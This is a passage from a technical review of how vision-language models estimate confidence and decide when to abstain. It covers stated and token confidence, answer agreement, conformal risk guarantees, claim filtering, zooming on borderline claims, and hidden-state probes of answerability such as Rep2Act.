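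Yang and colleagues then tested what the improved confidence score depended on. When they hid everything the trained model had written about the question, including its description of the image, its reasoning and its answer, its confidence rose slightly, by an average of 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its confidence was on average only 0.065 lower for a text with one deliberate error than for a correct text, a smaller drop than the 0.084 measured before training. The confidence of a smaller version of the trained model also did not fall systematically after it wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck".

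So the trained model may have learned which questions it tends to get right without learning to check the answer it has just given. Its confidence is still useful for ranking answers, since an AUROC of 0.768 is well above chance, and the model still had the image and question when its own text was hidden. But a selection function that relies on this confidence will miss an unusual mistake on a question that looks easy. The images in these benchmarks are also meant to support an answer, so the results do not show whether the trained confidence falls when the image doesn't contain the answer.

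### Confidence in degraded images

Steadily degrading an image is a more direct test, because confidence should fall as the evidence disappears. *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added increasing noise to the parts of images that contained the key evidence. Accuracy dropped sharply, but confidence computed from token probabilities hardly changed. *Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) asked three commercial models for their confidence about corrupted images. Their estimates got worse as the corruption increased, mostly because the models were overconfident. *MedQ-Deg* (2026) tested models on medical images, and every model became more overconfident as image quality fell. At the worst quality, the weaker models were generally the most overconfident.

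In the study by Ferdous, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy on food photographs fell from 99% to 22% in the darkest condition, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Its average stated confidence was still 0.87, which gave an ECE of 0.65. The average token probability fell by less than 0.06, and its AUROC was 0.62, with an uncertainty range that included chance (0.5).

Recalibrating the model on clean photographs made its calibration worse on dark ones. Temperature scaling cut the ECE on clean images from 0.090 to 0.002 but raised it from 0.650 to 0.756 on the darkest ones. The model had been slightly underconfident on the clean photographs, so the correction increased its confidence on all images. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before giving the picture to the model. That would catch a dark photograph, but not a sharp one that shows the wrong side of a bottle.

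### Asking the model to check itself

Another method, called P(True), is to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true. A developer with access to token probabilities can use the probability that the model assigns to "true" as the score. Without that access, the model has to state a probability, which makes the score a second kind of stated confidence. Either version requires one extra call to the model.

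Having a model check its own answer may help if the first answer was careless. But because the check relies on the same model, image and background knowledge, it is likely to miss the mistake, especially when the wrong answer fits the question well.

### Agreement between answers

A developer can also ask the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks its tokens, and count how often the answers agree. Madhusudhan and colleagues took ten answers per question from Sonnet 4.5 and treated the system as abstaining unless more than half agreed. This method works through any interface, but taking ten answers costs ten times as much as taking one, and the method fails when the model makes the same mistake each time.

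Counting matching answers is also harder with free text, since "tomato soup" and "it's a tin of tomato soup" are the same answer. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed for language models in 2023, therefore groups answers by meaning first. If a share p_i of the answers falls into group i, the entropy is −Σ p_i log p_i. Suppose six of ten answers mean tomato, three lentil and one pumpkin. The entropy is 0.90 with natural logarithms. It would be zero if all ten meant tomato, however they were worded. Another model has to judge which answers are equivalent, which adds computation and introduces errors. Madhusudhan and colleagues did not test semantic entropy and describe its use with images as largely unexplored.

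Repeating the question word for word may miss an answer that depends on how the question is phrased. Khan and Fu (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, therefore vary the question:

1. The main model answers the original question.
2. A second, much smaller model receives the image and that answer, and writes a new question to which the answer would fit.
3. The main model answers the new question.
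4. After several rounds, the score is the share of new questions that produced the original answer.

The method can be used without access to the main model's probabilities or any labelled examples from it, but each round requires one extra call to each model, and the second model has to learn to write questions.

Khan and Fu proposed checking whether a model's answers agree across rephrased questions because ordinary confidence worked only on familiar questions. When BLIP, a model with about 200 million parameters, withheld the 40% of its answers with the lowest confidence on VQA v2, the dataset it was trained on, the rest were almost all correct. On questions that required outside knowledge, and on questions people wrote to fool such models, about 40% of the remaining answers were wrong even after it withheld half. Agreement rose with accuracy on all three datasets, though it rose least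 on the questions written to fool models.

How the second model writes its questions creates a problem when the original question has no answer. Suppose the main model guesses that a tin with no visible label contains tomato soup. The second model then writes questions whose answer should be "tomato soup", and their wording may lead the main model to repeat its guess. Agreement would then be high because the guess had shaped the questions.

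### Comparing an answer with remembered examples

The scores above all depend on the model that gave the answer. The plug-and-play method of Sarkar and colleagues instead uses a separate and usually much smaller model, such as CLIP. This model turns images and texts into vectors and places matching pairs close together. The simplest score is the similarity between the vectors of the image and the proposed answer or caption.

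Sarkar and colleagues found this raw similarity unreliable because pictures of the same thing can get quite different scores for the same label, and the typical score varies from one subject to another, so no single threshold suits every subject. On a set of images of human actions, for instance, the scores for correct labels were close together for some actions and widely scattered for others.

The method first retrieves the stored images most similar to the new one, along with their captions. It takes a weighted average of the caption vectors to estimate the vector of a correct caption, then measures how close the proposed caption is to that average. It compares this score with the scores of similar but wrong captions, so the proposed caption has to score higher than they do instead of reaching a fixed similarity. The method needs no training, but it does need a collection of image-text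 pairs, and it usually works better when that collection matches the subject.

The researchers tested the method on captions, image-text matching and classification, but not on unanswerable questions. It should help when an answer contradicts what similar pictures show, but it may give a high score to an answer that is merely typical. For example, if most stored pictures of similar tins have captions that mention tomato soup, "tomato soup" will score well for a tin whose label faces away from the camera.

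### What happens when the question has no answer

Madhusudhan and colleagues tested four of these scores on the exam and document questions of MM-AQA. They tested stated confidence, agreement and P(True) with Sonnet 4.5, and token probability with Qwen2.5-VL-32B. As before, "right" is a percentage of the answerable questions and "abstained" is a percentage of the unanswerable ones. MCC is the paper's extended version of the Matthews correlation coefficient.

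| Score | Exams: right | Exams: abstained | Exams: MCC | Documents: right | Documents: abstained | Documents: MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 60.7 | 5.5 | 0.113 | 60.0 | 76.6 | 0.368 |
| Agreement across ten answers | 49.0 | 17.3 | −0.109 | 41.4 | 69.2 | 0.083 |
| P(True) | 29.3 | 84.9 | 0.111 | 35.1 | 84.7 | 0.119 |
| Token probability | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Agreement used a fixed majority rule. For every other score, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest MCC on the test questions themselves, so those figures are upper limits on what a designer could expect from a threshold chosen in advance. The best threshold for stated confidence, rated from 1 to 5, also differed between the two halves. The system did best when it abstained only at a rating of 1 on exams, but at 4 or below on documents.

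The extended MCC makes some of these results hard to interpret. At the threshold of 1, the published percentages imply that the system abstained on about 14 unanswerable exam questions and almost no answerable ones. At a threshold of 4, it would have abstained on about 149 of the 253 unanswerable questions and 101 of the 300 answerable ones. The MCC is lower at 4 (0.068), but if a right answer gains one point and an error loses one, the total score improves from about −175 to −17. Stated confidence on exam questions is therefore more informative than its best MCC suggests, although never answering would have scored slightly better, at 0.

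The published figures imply that the system abstained on about 12% of the answerable exam questions and 17% of the unanswerable ones. Agreement was therefore a weak sign that a question was answerable, even though its MCC was negative. The zeros for token probability also reflect the extended MCC, since a slightly informative score can come out below the 0 that the paper lists for total abstention. The area under the risk-coverage curve was also close to chance.

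Even allowing for this, the scores did poorly. That is to be expected, because they estimate how likely an answer is, or how likely the model is to repeat it, and neither depends directly on whether the image supports the answer. Suppose a user asks about the colour of a banana hidden inside a closed lunchbox. The model may give "yellow" a high probability, report 95% confidence, and rate the answer as true when prompted to check it. Ten samples would all be "yellow", so the semantic entropy would be zero, and rephrasing the question would not change the answer. The model is consistent and confident because the word "banana" is enough to produce the answer.

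Some of these confidence scores may be well calibrated even if the model answers without relying on the image. For example, a model that answers "yellow" when asked the color of a banana will usually be right, because most bananas are yellow. Like the p in Chow's rule, the scores estimate the chance that an answer is right for any reason, including a lucky guess.

The same reasoning suggests that confidence scores should work when a question's wording gives the model few clues to the answer. If someone asks for an expiry date that the photograph does not show, ten samples may contain ten different dates, and agreement would correctly be low. This could help explain why stated confidence did better on questions about documents, which often call for a particular figure, than on multiple-choice exam questions. Madhusudhan and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they report that the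 model was highly confident about exam questions whether or not they were answerable.

The results on document questions fit the same idea. At the threshold of 4, the system abstained on 96.4% of questions with a blurred figure, but on only 34.1% of those with a contradictory caption added. In the latter, the original document was intact, so the model could still find a definite answer and be confident in it.

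Better calibration can't solve this problem, because rescaling gives equal raw scores equal new values. If a visible yellow banana and a hidden one both get a raw score of 0.95, a selection function can separate them only if it also uses information about whether the banana is in view.

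## Abstention with a statistical guarantee

A system that uses a confidence score to decide when to abstain needs a threshold below which it declines to answer. Designers usually choose this threshold using labelled examples, but the error rate on later questions may be higher than the one they measured. Conformal methods choose the threshold so that a limit on errors also applies to later questions, regardless of the model or the quality of its confidence scores. They cannot make poor scores more informative, so a system with poor scores must abstain more often to meet the limit.

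### Split conformal prediction

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most widely used version, split conformal prediction, for a classifier that gives each possible label a probability. The designer sets aside a few hundred labelled examples that the model did not see in training. These are called calibration examples, although the method does not require the model's confidence to be calibrated. The procedure is as follows:

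1. Give each calibration example a score that is high when the model does badly, such as 1 minus the probability of the right label.
2. Choose an error rate α, such as 0.1, and sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
3. Use the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off.
4. For a new input, output every label whose score is at or below the cut-off.

With 19 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the cut-off is the 18th smallest score, because 20 × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.8, the system outputs every label with a probability of at least 0.2. The output might be just "tomato" for a clear photograph of a soup tin, but "tomato", "lentil" and "pumpkin" for a blurred one.

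The output will include the right label at least 90% of the time if the new example and the 19 calibration examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The score of the new input's right label is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places when ranked with the calibration scores. It is within the cut-off if it is in one of the first 18 places, which has a probability of 18/20. Examples drawn independently from the same source are exchangeable. The guarantee does not cover a system calibrated on web photographs and later used on photographs from blind users, because the two sets are not exchangeable.

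The argument doesn't depend on the quality of the model. If the scores were random noise, the output would be a random selection of labels, large enough to include the right one 90% of the time. But with fewer than nine examples and α = 0.1, the position in step 3 is greater than n, so the system has to output every label.

Papers on conformal prediction use "coverage" to mean the probability that the output contains the right label, not the share of questions that a system answers.

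### Large answer sets as a reason to abstain

A set of three soups is not very useful as an answer, but its size shows that the model could not narrow down the possibilities. A simple selection function would therefore answer when the set contains one label and abstain when it contains more.

The 90% guarantee applies to all the sets together, so more than 10% of the single answers can be wrong. Suppose that 40 out of 100 sets contain just one label. Ten of the 100 sets may miss the right label, and if all ten are among those 40, 25% of the answers are wrong. Unanswerable questions have no right label to score in step 1, so the method can include them only if "unanswerable" is one of the labels.

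Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management*, use two cut-offs instead of one. The system gives a single answer when the model's highest probability is large, gives a set of possible answers when it is moderate, and abstains when it is small. They used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a reward, to choose the two error rates that determine the cut-offs. The reward rose with accuracy and fell with larger sets and more abstentions.

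Tayebati and colleagues aimed to control how often the right option appears in the output, either alone or in a set. With a target of 90%, the open model LLaVA-v1.6-34B averaged 93.4% on five multiple-choice image benchmarks. However, their measure also gives credit when the system abstains and so avoids a wrong guess, so 93.4% is not the share of outputs that contained the right option. As they describe the training, the system also tests each pair of error rates on the test set, which would make the results optimistic. They acknowledge that a learned policy may distort the theoretical guarantee. The 90% is best read as an empirical result rather than something the method ensures.

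### Conformal risk control

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) applies the conformal approach directly to the decision to abstain, using text-only questions and answers. It assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to a right answer or an abstention. Raising the confidence threshold turns some answers into abstentions, so it can lower the loss but never raise it.

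This makes it possible to use conformal risk control, a general method that other researchers had developed. Let E be the number of wrong answers that the system gives to n calibration questions at some threshold. The designer picks the lowest threshold at which

(E + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 in the numerator allows for the worst case, in which the system gets the next question wrong. With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.05, the system may give at most four wrong answers. If the calibration questions and the next question are exchangeable, the probability of a wrong answer to the next question is at most 5%.

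That 5% is a share of all questions, including those the system declines to answer, the same quantity as Traub and colleagues' generalised risk. If the system answers 20 questions out of 100 and gets five wrong, it stays within the limit even though a quarter of its answers are wrong. The probability is also an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold with a higher error rate.

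In one experiment, Gemini Pro answered questions about when a person could have gone somewhere, given a list of sightings. The confidence score was based on how many of ten further answers the model judged to agree with the first. With a limit of 10% and 3,200 calibration questions, the system abstained on 11.7% of the test questions and answered 8.2% of them wrongly, which is about 9% of the answers it gave.

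### Certifying a threshold

A user usually cares more about selective risk, the error rate among the answers given. Conformal risk control in this form doesn't apply to selective risk, because raising the threshold can increase it. In the earlier example with ten answers, cutting coverage from 60% to 40% raised the risk from 16.7% to 25%.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, solve this by treating the choice of a threshold as a series of statistical tests. The designer lists some candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration data, then tests the hypothesis that each one's risk is above the limit. A threshold passes if the data would be very unlikely under that hypothesis. The designer may use any threshold that passes, and normally chooses the one with the highest coverage.

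The simplest case is a threshold at which the system answers n calibration questions and gets all of them right. If its true risk were r, the probability of no errors would be (1 − r)ⁿ. To be wrong with a probability of at most δ, the designer finds the risk at which this probability equals δ, which gives an upper bound of

1 − δ^(1/n).

Certifying a risk of at most 5% with 90% confidence (δ = 0.1) requires at least 45 answered calibration questions, even if the system makes no errors. In that case, the bound is just under 5% with 45 answers and just over 5% with 44.

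Testing more thresholds increases the chance that a bad one passes by luck. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing δ among the tests. With 17 thresholds, each test uses δ = 0.1/17 ≈ 0.0059, and the number of answers needed, if all are correct, rises from 45 to 101. If some are wrong, the test needs more.

| Risk to certify | Errors among the answers | Answers needed, one threshold | Answers needed, 17 thresholds |
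|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 45 | 101 |
| 5% | 1 | 77 | 142 |
| 1% | 0 | 230 | 512 |

These are counts of answered questions, so the designer has to label more examples than that. If the system answers 20% of questions at the threshold, getting 101 answers takes about 505 labelled examples.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a way to avoid dividing δ. The designer tests the thresholds in a fixed order, usually from strictest to loosest, and stops at the first failure. A bad threshold can then pass only if the first bad one in the order passes, which happens with probability at most δ. But the strictest threshold may accept too few questions to certify anything. If it accepts 30 calibration questions, it fails the 5% test even if every answer is correct, and the procedure stops there. The designer therefore has to start from a threshold that is likely to accept enough questions, and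 choose it without looking at the calibration data.

### Removing single claims from a response

If a description of a photograph contains twelve claims and two are false, withholding all of it would waste the other ten. *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes ConfLVLM, a method that splits each response into separate claims, scores each claim against the image, removes those at or below a threshold, and joins the rest into a new response. If no claims remain, the system abstains.

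To set the threshold, the researchers find the lowest threshold that would leave an acceptable response for each calibration image. They then apply the ranking step from split conformal prediction to these thresholds, which limits the probability that a response still contains more error than a chosen tolerance to at most α. With a tolerance of zero and α = 0.1, at least 90% of responses should contain no false claims, counting empty responses as successes.

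In the main test, the open model LLaVA-1.5 described photographs, 400 for calibration and 100 for testing. Before filtering, 87.8% of its responses contained at least one error. Filtering reduced this to the 10% target with every score the researchers tried, including the probability of the claim's wording without the image. That score can't measure whether the photograph supports a claim, so the guarantee depends little on the quality of the score.

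To achieve this, the filter also removed many true claims. With the image-matching model CLIP as the scorer, it removed 95.3% of LLaVA-1.5's false claims, but its published scores imply that about two-thirds of all the claims it removed were true. For GPT-4o-mini, which made fewer mistakes, about 95% of the removed claims were true.

A higher tolerance preserves more of the text but weakens the guarantee. For chest X-ray reports generated by the medical model MAIRA-2, raising the tolerance from 0 to 3 cut the abstention rate by more than half. A claim that contradicts the physician's report counts as 3, so at a tolerance of 3, a response with one contradiction would still be acceptable.

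A better score can reduce abstention without loosening the limit. In *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026), the model that wrote the response also checks each claim in it. The model is prompted to say whether the claim is true based on the image, and the score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". This is a version of P(True) applied to single claims. On LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, the score had an AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.631 for CLIP. The share of responses that lost all their claims fell from 57% with ConfLVLM to 25% with IntroConformal.

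IntroConformal instead limits the share of a response's remaining claims that are false, averaged over all responses, with an empty response counted as zero. The researchers tested each threshold at 10%, but allowing for up to 20,000 candidate thresholds raises the guaranteed limit to 17%. They also took the candidates from the calibration scores, although the standard proof requires a list fixed in advance. This should matter little because each candidate depends on only one of the 400 calibration responses.

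The test results suggest that IntroConformal's lower abstention rate did not come from an easier target, even though the two events differ. On the stricter measure, 91% of its responses contained no false claim, compared with 90% for ConfLVLM. Both percentages must include empty responses. Out of every 100 responses, ConfLVLM therefore left roughly 43 with any text, about ten of which contained a false claim, while IntroConformal left 75, about nine of which did.

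The improvement did not hold in every case. When LLaVA-1.5 described specific kinds of birds, dogs and cars, abstention rose from 61% with ConfLVLM to 78%. On the same task, abstention fell from 63% to 8% for Phi-3.5-Vision, another open model. These results come from test sets of 100 to 116 images, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

The percentage a paper can report depends heavily on the choice of event. Suppose a filter processes 100 responses, removes every claim from 60 of them, and leaves four claims in each of the other 40. Eight of those 40 contain two false claims each. Then 8% of all responses contain a false claim, which is the figure ConfLVLM limits. The average false share, as IntroConformal defines it, is 4%. But 10% of the remaining claims are false, and 20% of the responses a user can read contain at least one false claim.

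### Zooming in before abstaining

*Look Again Before You Abstain* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces budgeted conformal evidence acquisition, in which a system that is unsure about a claim, such as whether a photograph contains a kite, examines the image more closely before abstaining. The method bounds the selective risk for claims, meaning the share of false claims among those the system asserts, and the bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ. An earlier system, ReCoVERR, also gathered more evidence before abstaining, but without a statistical guarantee.

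The confidence score compares the claim's likelihood with and without the image:

s = ℓ(image) − ℓ(black image).

Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the claim's tokens. A claim that is likely only because of its wording gets a score near zero, because blacking out the image hardly changes its likelihood. However, the score measures visual dependence, which Kim and colleagues distinguish from answerability.

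If the score is clearly high or low, the system decides immediately. If the score is borderline, for example between −1 and 1, the system also scores five overlapping crops, four from the corners and one from the centre. It then replaces ℓ(image) with the highest score from the full image and the crops. A small kite takes up more of a crop than of the full photograph, so its score should rise. In one example that used CLIP to choose the crops, the score for "there is a kite" rose from 0.08 to 1.30.

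Keeping the old threshold (0.16 in that example) with the new score breaks the guarantee. Because the system takes the highest value from several views, zooming can raise a score but never lower it. The system therefore asserts everything it would have asserted before, plus additional claims, and the calibration data provide no limit on the errors among those. Suppose the original claims have a risk of 5%, the additional claims make up 60% of the new total, and 25% of those additional claims are false. The overall risk is then 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 25% = 17%.

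Researchers can correct this by putting the calibration claims through the same process, including the band, the crops and the choice of the highest value, and certifying a threshold for the resulting scores. In the kite example, the threshold rises from 0.16 to 0.49. The kite claim still passes with a score of 1.30, but an absent object that a misleading crop raises to 0.3 no longer does. Researchers must also choose the borderline band before looking at the calibration data. If they defined it as, say, the middle third of the calibration scores, how each calibration claim is treated would depend on the other claims, and the proof would fail.

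Xu and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on 3,000 photographs, each paired with one claim about an object that was present or absent. They randomly split the photographs into calibration and test halves 300 times, with δ = 0.1 and 17 thresholds. The table gives the share of claims that the system asserted at each risk limit, and how often the error rate on the test half exceeded the 10% limit.

| Procedure | Coverage, 5% limit | Coverage, 10% limit | Coverage, 20% limit | Splits over the 10% limit |
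|---|---|---|---|---|
| No zooming, certified | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0% |
| Zooming on every claim, certified | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0% |
| Zooming on borderline claims, certified | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0% |
| Zooming, new threshold without the Bonferroni correction | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 11% |
| Zooming, old threshold | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 100% |

The old threshold gave the highest coverage but exceeded the risk limit on every split. With the repair, zooming on borderline claims raised certified coverage at 10% risk from 0.23 to 0.32, using about two extra model passes per claim. Zooming on every claim took five passes and did not help at this limit, because it also raised the scores of many false claims.

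At 5% risk, zooming reduced certified coverage from 0.14 to 0.06. The researchers chose among seven bands as well as 17 thresholds, so the correction had to cover 119 combinations. By the formula above, a combination then needs 139 error-free answers instead of 101. When they applied an equally strict correction to the system that didn't zoom, its coverage fell to 0.04. The larger search therefore caused the loss at 5%, not zooming itself. A designer who wants a 5% limit would still do better with the simpler system.

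The method also worked on claims from LLaVA-1.5's own captions; 20.6% of these claims were false. At a 10% risk limit, zooming raised certified coverage from 0.24 to 0.34. At 5%, the procedure certified nothing with or without zooming. At 20%, which is close to the original error rate, zooming made no real difference.

The score worked less well for other kinds of claim. For "A is to the left of B", blacking out the image lowered the likelihood of the true and false versions about equally, and the AUROC was only 0.574. Xu and colleagues got 0.765 by comparing the original image with its mirror image, because mirroring makes a true claim about left and right false. Turning the image upside down did not work for claims about above and below, probably because models are rarely trained on upside-down scenes. For counting, colours and relative size, no method they tried did much better than chance,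 and certified coverage fell to zero.

Zooming can help only when the photograph contains the missing detail. If the date on a medicine bottle is on the back, cropping a photograph of the front will not reveal it. The experiments do not test such cases, since the researchers labelled claims about absent objects as false. "There is a kite" is false when the photograph shows no kite, but a claim about a hidden date may well be true. A system with this guarantee may still assert too many claims that the image can neither confirm nor rule out.

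### Limits of the guarantee

All of these guarantees are averages over questions. Suppose 80% of a system's answers are about food and 2.5% of those are wrong, while the other 20% are about medicines and 40% of those are wrong. The overall risk is 10%, so the system meets a 10% limit, but someone who asks only about medicines gets a wrong answer 40% of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the simple score described above tends to miss the right label too often for difficult groups and less often than necessary for easy ones.

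A designer can set a separate threshold for each group, but each group then needs its own calibration examples. At 5% risk with 17 thresholds, two groups need at least 101 answered questions each. Separate thresholds don't help with groups that nobody defined, and each guarantee is still an average over a group, not a guarantee for any particular photograph. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in medicine, a guarantee for all patients together may hold even if the error rate is higher for some of them.

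The guarantees also limit only errors, so a system that always abstains satisfies every one of them. This can happen in practice when calibration data are scarce. When Xu and colleagues repeated their certification with about 500 images for each of four models, coverage at 10% risk was zero or close to it, and at most 0.04 even with zooming. The guarantee held in every case, but the systems answered so few questions that they were nearly useless.

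The procedure of Angelopoulos and colleagues can also limit false abstentions, because it can test several risks together. A designer could require a threshold to have, for instance, at most 5% selective risk and at most 30% false abstentions. If the confidence score is too weak to meet both limits, no threshold will pass. Learning this before deployment is more useful than having a 5% guarantee that the system meets by refusing most questions. None of the methods for images described above limits false abstentions in this way.

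### What has to be labelled

The guarantee assumes that the calibration labels are correct, which is a strong assumption for free text. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used their own judgement on 100 pairs to check automatic ways of deciding whether a response matched the right answer. On the questions with long answers, a common word-overlap measure made 45 mistakes, and the language model made four when asked to judge similarity. They calculated that the measured error rate could still be up to five percentage points lower than the true one, on average.

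For the image methods, a language model supplied many of the labels. In the IntroConformal study, one person checked 372 of GPT-5.4's labels and agreed with 86% of them. To test the effect of random mistakes, the researchers reversed some of the labels for LLaVA-1.5's photograph descriptions. Reversing 5% of the labels raised abstention from 25% to 53.5%, and reversing 15% raised it to 77.1%. The error rate fell, because the mistakes made the calibration responses look worse than they were and led to a stricter threshold. Systematic mistakes could have the opposite effect. If the labelling model tends to accept the same plausible but invented details as the model under test, the threshold will be too loose, and the calibration data will not reveal the problem.

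The guarantee covers unanswerable questions only if the calibration set contains them, in about the proportion in which users ask them. A limit certified on answerable questions alone does not show how the system treats unanswerable ones, and neither does a risk-coverage curve drawn only from answerable questions.

Each calibration question also needs a label for whether the image supports an answer. With an ordinary answer key, the procedure would count lucky guesses as successes and might lower the threshold. To limit unsupported answers, the designer has to count every answer to an unanswerable question as an error.

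A designer can also limit these answers separately, by calibrating on unanswerable questions alone. If the threshold is set so that the system answers at most four of 99 such questions, conformal risk control limits the chance of answering the next unanswerable question to 5%. At the VizWiz rate of 28.6%, finding 99 unanswerable questions would require labelling about 350 questions from users. The limit holds however common unanswerable questions are, provided the mix of kinds stays the same, so a guarantee calibrated on dark photographs doesn't cover sharp photographs of the wrong side of a bottle.

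Unlike correctness labels, answerability labels can be reused after a model update. Whether a photograph shows the expiry date, for example, does not depend on the model, so the designer only has to compute new scores and a new threshold. Correctness labels depend on what the model wrote, so a new model needs new labels, or at least a new comparison with the answer key.

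## Using the model's internal signals of answerability

A conformal method is only as useful as the score it uses, so researchers have looked for a better signal in the vectors that a model computes before it writes anything. In some models, these vectors separate answerable from unanswerable questions quite well, even when the model answers both.

### Hidden states and linear probes

Each layer of a language model computes a new vector, called a hidden state, for every token. The hidden state of the last token in the prompt matters most here because it can combine information from the whole image and question, and the model computes its first output token from it.

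A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, with weights fitted to labelled examples. If the sum is usually high for answerable questions and low for unanswerable ones, the hidden state contains information about answerability that a simple calculation can extract.

He and Chen built such a probe from averages. They computed the mean hidden state of the answerable training questions in their VAD-R benchmark, μ_A, and that of the unanswerable ones, μ_U. The difference between the two means gives a direction, d = (μ_A − μ_U) / ‖μ_A − μ_U‖, and a question with hidden state h gets the score

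z = (h − m) · d / σ,

where m is the midpoint between the two means and σ is the spread of the training scores. A positive score puts the question on the answerable side.

The AUROC measures this separation as the probability that a random answerable question scores higher than a random unanswerable one. The training set had 1,226 questions, and the evaluation used another 326. In layer 31 of 36 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the AUROC was 91.95% when the prompt asked whether the question was answerable. The same direction still gave 90.01% when the prompt contained only the question, yet with that prompt the model abstained on only 13.3% of the unanswerable test questions. For the 7B model, the corresponding AUROC was 93.98% in layer 22. That figure is slightly optimistic because the layer was chosen for its results on the same 326 questions.

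### What a readable signal shows

He and Chen conclude that the models already encode answerability but fail to act on it. The models "know" that many of the questions are unanswerable only in the sense that the information is present and some prompt can bring it out. That information doesn't normally govern their responses.

Even the weaker claim needs care, because a probe can pick up any feature that correlates with its labels. If the unanswerable questions tend to be about small objects in crowded scenes, a direction that represents "small and crowded" would separate them from the answerable ones without representing missing evidence. VAD-R rules out the simplest shortcuts, since classifiers given only the question or only the image did no better than chance. But each of those classifiers learned from about 240 questions, compared with 1,226 for the probe, and whether the object asked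 about is small depends on both the question and the image.

A probe also can't show that the model uses the information. To test that, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the response changes.

Kim and colleagues tested InstructBLIP, a 2023 model, on 10,000 questions from UNK-VQA and found almost no signal of answerability. A probe on the output of its connecting network had an AUROC of 0.52, a probe on its representation of the question had 0.51, and combining these with confidence and other measurements reached only 0.53. Possible reasons for the difference from VAD-R are that the model is older, that the probes did not use the last prompt token in the late layers of the language model, and that some UNK-VQA questions are "unanswerable" only because they require higher-level knowledge. Finding a signal in one model on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that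 it will appear in other models or on other benchmarks.

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues masked the part of the image that a question was about. The model's confidence in its original answer fell by 0.143 on average, compared with 0.026 when they masked a random area of the same size, so the model was using the relevant part of the image. But the size of the fall predicted answerability with an AUROC of 0.5004, which is chance level, so it was useless for deciding when to abstain.

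### Rep2Act: deciding before answering

He and Chen designed Rep2Act to turn the internal signal into an explicit decision. The model writes a letter, A for answerable or U for unanswerable, then its reasoning, then its response. It chooses the letter as follows:

1. A small classifier, the routing head, takes the last prompt token's hidden states from several late layers (25 to 35 in the 3B model), averages them after scaling each to the same length, and outputs a probability that the question is answerable.
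2. The model's ordinary scores for the tokens "A" and "U" give another probability.
3. The system takes a weighted average of the two, with equal weights for the 3B model. If the average is at least 0.5, it writes A, and otherwise U.
4. The model generates the rest of the text with that letter in its context.

If the routing head gives 0.4 and the token scores give 0.7, for example, the average is 0.55 and the model answers.

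Training uses the standard language-modelling loss and three additional ones. The routing loss penalises the routing head for giving the correct letter a low probability. The signed margin loss acts on the token scores v_A and v_U:

max(0, 1 − s(v_A − v_U)),

where s is +1 for an answerable question and −1 for an unanswerable one. If the question is unanswerable and U leads A by 0.4, the loss is 0.6. It reaches zero only when the correct letter leads by at least 1.

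The route-contrastive loss addresses responses that contradict the letter, such as a U followed by a confident answer. The researchers give the model the same reference text twice, once after the correct letter and once after the wrong one. The loss is zero when the text's average negative log-probability per token is at least 0.1 lower after the correct letter.

He and Chen first trained the routing head with the rest of the model frozen. They then trained it together with LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to a model's weights. They used the 1,226 VAD-R training questions and 3,406 examples from other datasets, half answerable and half not.

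On the 300 test questions, the share of correct decisions to answer or abstain rose from 56.67% to 86.33% for the 3B model, and from 59.33% to 88.67% for the 7B model. The 3B model now abstained on 86.0% of the unanswerable questions, but also on 13.3% of the answerable ones, all of which it had previously answered. If 28.6% of questions were unanswerable, as in VizWiz, and these rates held, the model would abstain correctly on about 25 of every 100 questions and wrongly on about 10. These percentages don't measure whether the answers were right.

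### How much the internal signal contributes

With one of the added losses missing, the 3B model did much worse. All the versions in this table kept the routing loss.

| Additional losses | Correct decisions | Responses consistent with the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither margin nor contrastive | 73.00% | 95.67% |
| Margin only | 78.33% | 89.00% |
| Contrastive only | 78.00% | 99.67% |
| Both | 86.33% | 99.33% |

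The margin loss improved the decisions but led to more responses that contradicted them. The contrastive loss corrected this problem. Together, the two losses added 13.33 percentage points, more than the sum of their separate gains.

But ordinary fine-tuning on detailed responses, with no decision letter, achieved most of the improvement. It reached 77.67%, 21 points above the original model and about 9 below Rep2Act.

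The routing head, the part that directly uses the hidden states, seems to matter least when the system makes its decision. The 3B model classified questions as answerable or not with 86.33% accuracy using the token scores alone and 87.33% with the routing head included, a difference of three questions. Adding the head made no difference for the 7B model. On its own, the 7B model's head had an AUROC of 91.84% but was only 63.33% accurate. It ranked the questions well, but 0.5 was a poor threshold for its scores. The head might still help during training, but none of the loss experiments removed it to test this.

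An earlier method, LVLM-LP, leaves the model unchanged and applies a simple classifier to the model's scores for the first output token. It was 80.67% accurate with the 3B model and 87.33% with the 7B model, where it was within three questions of Rep2Act. Semantic entropy, which compares sampled answers, was 69.00% accurate with the 3B model and 67.67% with the 7B model.

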